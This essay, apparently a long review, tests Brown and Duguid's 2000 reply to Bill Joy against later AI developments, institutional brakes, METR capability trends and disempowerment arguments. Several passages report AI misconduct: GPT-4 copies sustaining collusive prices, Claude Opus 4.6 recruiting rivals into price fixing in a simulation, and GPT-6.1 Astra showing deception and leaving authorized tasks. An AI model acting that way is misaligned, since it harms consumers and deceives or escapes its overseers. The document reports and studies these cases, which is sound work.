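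The forecast did better on robots, which have lagged behind language models. In 2000 Brown and Duguid mentioned reports that Toyota was considering replacing robots with people on many production lines. The world's factories had about 750,000 industrial robots then and 4.66 million in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of these repeat programmed movements. Robots that respond to their surroundings are more recent. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

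General-purpose language models can also control a robot, at least in simulation. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is far from reliable, but Brown and Duguid did not consider in their reply that a program built for language might control a body at all.

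Brown and Duguid also wrote that robots were a long way from making good dance partners. In January 2025, sixteen humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed a folk dance with human dancers on state television. The robots followed set choreography, which is easier than partnering someone who may miss a step.

"A long time to come" is too vague to be strictly false, and for language it turned out to be about twenty years. But Joy was writing about 2030, and his date for AI now looks much better than Brown and Duguid's doubts. They also claimed that bots would improve without becoming rivals to people, because bots were inept at work that calls for judgment, initiative or tacit understanding. They mistook the limits of software in 2000 for lasting limits of machines.

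### Debates, cartels and conventions

The reply's list of what artificial life would have to do before it threatened society was partly a joke. Besides surviving a committee meeting, joining a union and passing a law, machines would have to enter a debate, sing in a choir, take a class, engineer a cartel or summon a constitutional convention. Researchers have since tested some of these abilities fairly directly.

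Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent without those facts, but with them it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the two differed.

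For cartels, the best-known experiment is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. They had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each copy was given the past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its own later use, but could not communicate with its rival. The researchers instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. In the standard version of this simulated market, where a unit costs 1 to make, competing sellers should settle on a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The higher price raises each seller's profit by about half.

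The programs kept prices above the competitive level, and kept them even higher when told not to undermine profits than when told that a lower price usually sells more. Their notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern contributed to the high prices. Most competition law would not treat this as a cartel because the sellers never made an agreement, which makes it harder to prosecute.

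In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a later simulation that also included an agreement. AI models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, recruited its three competitors into fixing prices.

Brown and Duguid's deeper point was that machines lack a social life. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) tested something close to this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They put language models in groups, typically of 24, and paired them at random. Both members of a pair chose a name from a short list and scored points if they chose the same one. Each model had a record of only its last few encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. A single name still came to dominate the population,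 though nobody had chosen it for the group. Some populations also favored particular names even though the models showed no such preference when tested alone. A minority that kept using a different name could overturn the established one if it was large enough.

Language models can form conventions with one another, and their individual habits do not fully predict the result. Brown and Duguid would probably recognize this finding, since they had long argued that studying individuals alone misses what a group does. It also counts against their belief that machines would stay outside social life. But the models agreed on arbitrary names in a game that people had designed, which is very different from the institutions Brown and Duguid listed.

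The other items depend less on ability. A machine cannot join a union or vote in a legislature unless people give it the standing to do so, but it can take part through someone who has that standing. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance about replacing stolen water meters, and the council's 36 members approved it before the councillor revealed how it had been written. Strictly speaking, the councillors passed the law, but the machine had taken part without being a member. The list was based on the assumption that a machine would have to enter society's institutions as a member, and it left out this shorter route.

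### What Brown and Duguid revised

Brown and Duguid's book went through two more editions. In the preface to the 2002 edition, which David Weinberger (2017) quotes in *The social life of info*, they described their target as the idea that information technology "can unproblematically replace the nuanced relations between people". The February 2017 edition included their reflections on what had happened since, with a preface called "Reassessing the Social" and a new introduction to every chapter, including "Agents and Angels", their chapter on bots. The publisher wrote in its description of the book that the pundits of 2000 had predicted the end of mass media, universities, politics and much else, and that "clearly, we are not living in that future".

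Weinberger, who wrote the introduction to that edition, thought the book held up well. He considered its main idea even more clearly true after the rise of social networks, and its criticism of companies that redesign work from a blank whiteboard still relevant. But Weinberger, by his own account a "cyberutopian" at the time, found the authors "pretty sour about the Net". He saw more people building knowledge together online than they had. His criticism is fair, because the book's best evidence was technicians telling one another stories, which the internet turned out to be very good at spreading.

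Brown's views on AI changed noticeably. He spoke at a Stanford conference in April 2017, and the abstract in mediaX's *Sense-Making & Making Sense* (2017) said that deep learning raised "fundamental ethical issues" but also made new behaviors and social practices possible. He wanted technologists to question institutions and public policy as well as their machines.

Brown explained what had changed his mind in a speech to graduates of the Pardee RAND school in California, *Commencement address for John Seely Brown* (2018). He recalled the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and called it "a major awakening" and, for him, the real beginning of the 21st century. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, the kind of learning the reply had said was missing. Brown did not mention the reply or Joy in the speech,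 or say that he was correcting himself.

Brown kept the 2000 conclusion that machines complement people, but he no longer based it on what machines did badly. By 2018 he was proposing to turn AI into "IA", intelligence augmentation, meaning systems that extend human abilities. He said this could enhance people's humanity "if we can get this right", which made complementarity something people had to design and might fail to achieve. He also quoted Henry Kissinger's question about what happens to societies that can no longer explain their machines' decisions, and suggested that AI might be both beauty and beast.

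Brown also told the graduates that the world's biggest problems were "wicked", meaning that they change as people try to solve them. People can learn about such a problem only by trying something, and every attempt can have lasting, unintended consequences. He was talking about public policy in general. But in their reply to Joy, he and Duguid had counted on society to notice trouble and correct it, which is harder if the corrections create new trouble.

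Brown's main evidence for augmentation was Lee himself, who said in a documentary that he had grown through the experience. Brown wrote that Lee won every tournament game in the two months after the match and had not lost a match since. The second claim was wrong, as Lee had lost several. Lee retired in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". One player's career is weak evidence for either side, but Lee's retirement does not support Brown's argument.

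Brown has continued in the same direction. *Future of Work & a New Culture of Learning*, an undated set of slides on his website, recommends a "generative dance" between people and machines. Its example is Steven Cramton and Zack Stephen, two amateurs who won a 2005 chess tournament that let players use computers. In *Reading the Context*, a Future Fluent podcast episode released on May 22, 2025, Brown said that looking for the solution, or even the right prompt, "doesn't compute anymore", because learning means constantly questioning one's surroundings. His website lists "Coevolution (Human+ AI)" among his current quests.

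Brown's most detailed recent statement is *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last of five authors. He and his co-authors call it "a serious mistake" to think of language models as agents like us, often smarter than us, and say this view will limit progress. They do not deny that AI has "awesome abilities" when it acts alone, and they include it as an agent in group discussions. But they expect more from a second role, in which AI collects and organizes what a group of people knows.

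Kehler and colleagues use an old method from psychology to turn comparisons into scores. Suppose ten people compare three designs for a spatula handle, two at a time. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and eight prefer B to C. The method finds the scores that would make those votes most likely, which they give as roughly 0.5 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C. The group now knows how strongly it prefers each design as well as the order, and the scores can change as new opinions come in. A second tool models how people weigh their own experience against what others have found, as bees do when one returns to the hive excited about a new flower bed. In this scheme, AI's role is closer to that of a committee's secretary than a member. The lead author, Thomas Kehler, is chief scientist of CrowdSmart.ai, so he has a professional interest in the approach.

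The scheme depends on people still having something to add. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They did relatively well at creating things, such as text or images, and relatively badly at making decisions, which is the main job of most committees.

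## The social-shaping argument in the AI risk debate of 2025 and 2026

The closest present counterpart to Brown and Duguid's reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a new species. They present the claim that AI is normal technology as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

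Narayanan and Kapoor object to utopian and dystopian forecasts alike because both treat AI as a separate and highly autonomous species. Brown and Duguid criticized the same two outlooks in 2001, arguing that euphoria and gloom about technology both rest on technological determinism.

### What the two arguments share, and where they part

Brown and Duguid, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect society to adopt new technology slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay more precisely. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, each of which has its own timescale. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In his example, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and larger changes come only when people adapt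 what they do. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly.

Both pairs of writers also distrust extrapolation. One of Brown and Duguid's better examples in 2001 was the "electronic cottage", the home office from which the internet would supposedly let people run their own businesses. They checked this against US labor statistics and found that between 1994 and 1999, as the internet spread, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell, for the first time in any five-year span since 1960. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly doubt that a model's exam results predict its economic effects. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Although the news favored their view, they replied in *A guide to understanding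 AI as normal technology* that anyone whose view of AI's future changed because of one product had poor evidence to begin with.

The resemblance does not show direct influence. Narayanan and Kapoor apply an established theory of how innovations spread, and Brown and Duguid themselves wrote that the idea that social forces shape technology was "hardly news".

Brown and Duguid's argument relied more on the limits of machines than Narayanan and Kapoor's does, and its claims about what software could not do have aged worst. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very advanced, and ask how people and machines would then divide the work. According to the outline of *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject only the idea of "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Their argument could therefore still hold if machines can talk and learn.

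Their remedies also differ. Brown and Duguid called for radically new institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor would first reduce uncertainty and then make society resilient enough to absorb a catastrophe it fails to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely more on ordinary friction, which slows the use of a technology even when no one intends it to, whereas Brown and Duguid wrote mostly about people who deliberately stopped something they feared.

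Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, calling the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Joy feared a discontinuity, and many people who worry about AI fear one now. With that condition, the framework is a reasonable bet against a discontinuity, but it cannot show that none is coming.

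### Can institutions keep up?

The nonprofit METR tests AI systems and summarizes the results as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

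Institutions take years to respond, and even the American reforms that Brown and Duguid admired took a few decades. Two or three more years of progress at the rate METR measured would be enough for AI to outpace most legislatures. Brown and Duguid would rightly object to extending METR's line for another decade, since that would be counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" again, but the concern about slow institutions doesn't depend on extending it that far.

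The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR may also have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

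The best reply is that METR measures what a model can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long people take to use it. METR's measure also works best where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

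Brown and Duguid gave a more basic reply in a note to the 2001 version. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had said that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind, and they answered that this assumes technology develops by a logic of its own. Investors and governments pay for the chips and researchers behind METR's trend, and they could pay for fewer.

These replies are convincing about hospitals and banks but much weaker about AI companies, where the people who build a model are also its first users and can immediately use it to help develop its successor. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution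 to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Narayanan said in Seoul that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But if it happens, slow adoption outside AI companies will do little to delay it.

### Brakes made of people

Brown and Duguid's brakes on technology are people, such as voters, judges, workers, customers and inspectors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when institutions no longer need these people. Their scenario requires neither a sudden takeover nor a plot by machines.

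They argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests in two ways. People deliberately influence them through votes, strikes and boycotts. Institutions also cannot function without human work and cooperation, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy is mainly people producing things for other people. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

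Kulveit and colleagues use the example of oil states, where a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. Workers would also gain little by striking if employers could replace them, and consumers with little money would gain little by boycotting.

One institution also cannot simply rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Brown and Duguid listed governments, markets and social movements as if each could restrain technology independently. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, all three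 rely on the same support and could fail together.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, gives the most direct answer. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the charge Brown and Duguid brought against Joy. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, so people look on while they lose their influence. Jedlička considers this unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single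 worldwide outcome less likely.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues write at length about the economy, culture and the state, and competition drives their scenario more than any inner logic of technology. They also consider revolt, and argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat. Jedlička shows that people will probably resist, but not that they will succeed, and accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. This suggests that people have the most power to slow AI before it can replace them, although that is also when the reason to do so is least obvious.

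Jedlička's own forecast is not reassuring either. It centers on a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. Brown and Duguid's examples of society responding to alarm were mostly orderly, such as new laws and associations. But Jedlička thinks the reaction to AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

### When rivals will not wait

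In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version of the view that Brown and Duguid rejected. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they examine. In the history of a single machine or law, people bargain, choose and change the design. Over long periods and across many societies, economic and military competition leaves fewer choices, because groups that refuse a decisive technology lose ground to groups that adopt it. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Because of it, a society may want to slow a technology down but be unable to do so without falling behind. Dafoe now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind.

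Japan, for example, had a real choice about technology as long as no stronger rival threatened it. Its rulers restricted firearms and foreign contact for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years a new government was running a railway and conscripting an army.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put firms and states in a similar position. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defense may fear one that does not. Firms and states could then all adopt AI faster than any of them wanted.

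Competition is also a social force, and people sometimes misjudge what it requires. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2001 that many countries had adopted nuclear power primarily because others had, which they attributed to envy of the neighbors. A race based on a mistaken belief can end when people correct the belief. Rivals can also agree to give up a weapon, as they did with biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly broke that agreement. Haste can also be bad for business. California suspended the driverless permits of General Motors' Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company ended its robotaxi program the following year.

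So competition does not always force adoption. But these replies work best when a technology offers a small or doubtful advantage, or when its harms appear quickly. AI that speeds up research or strengthens an army may offer a large advantage and cause harms that take longer to notice. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a serious problem for any limit that one company or country adopts alone, but less of a problem for rules that also bind its rivals.

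### Brakes in use in 2026

Recent cases differ in whether the brakes acted on AI's development, its release or only its use. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

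OpenAI had already built the model, so the pause delayed only its release. The pause was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Brown and Duguid would have approved of it. They wrote in 2001 that delay and hesitation "are not necessarily bad, particularly when speed is part of the problem". But OpenAI imposed the pause on itself, under standards that it wrote and could change. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which gives it a commercial reason to relax them if its rivals do not have similar ones.

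Laws could remove that difficulty by binding every company in a country. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would restrain developers mainly through that power to block models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would also let the government slow development by limiting how fast capabilities grow.

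None of the three was law on December 4, so they aren't slowing anything yet. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's current rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

The evidence of slow adoption is stronger. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Slow adoption limits only the use of AI, and nobody slowed it for the sake of safety. Many firms may not have found a product worth buying, in which case a better product would speed adoption. The figure also counts any business that uses AI at all, so it does not show how much work AI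 does. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is already above 60%.

Brown and Duguid also counted on biology laboratories to check one another, through rivalry as well as cooperation. They did not make this claim about AI companies, but it is worth testing there because outsiders cannot slow down something they know nothing about.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was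 part of the job. The three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle who is right. By either account, the episode did not slow the development, release or use of a model. The episode matters because outside evaluators depend on what employees are willing and allowed to tell them. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they share with METR.

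METR ran into a related problem with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, despite having unusually good access to the company. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing such details might speed up the race. But it also means that rivalry and openness conflicted here, whereas Brown and Duguid expected the two together to make laboratories safer. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers elsewhere cannot check whether they would have chosen the same one.
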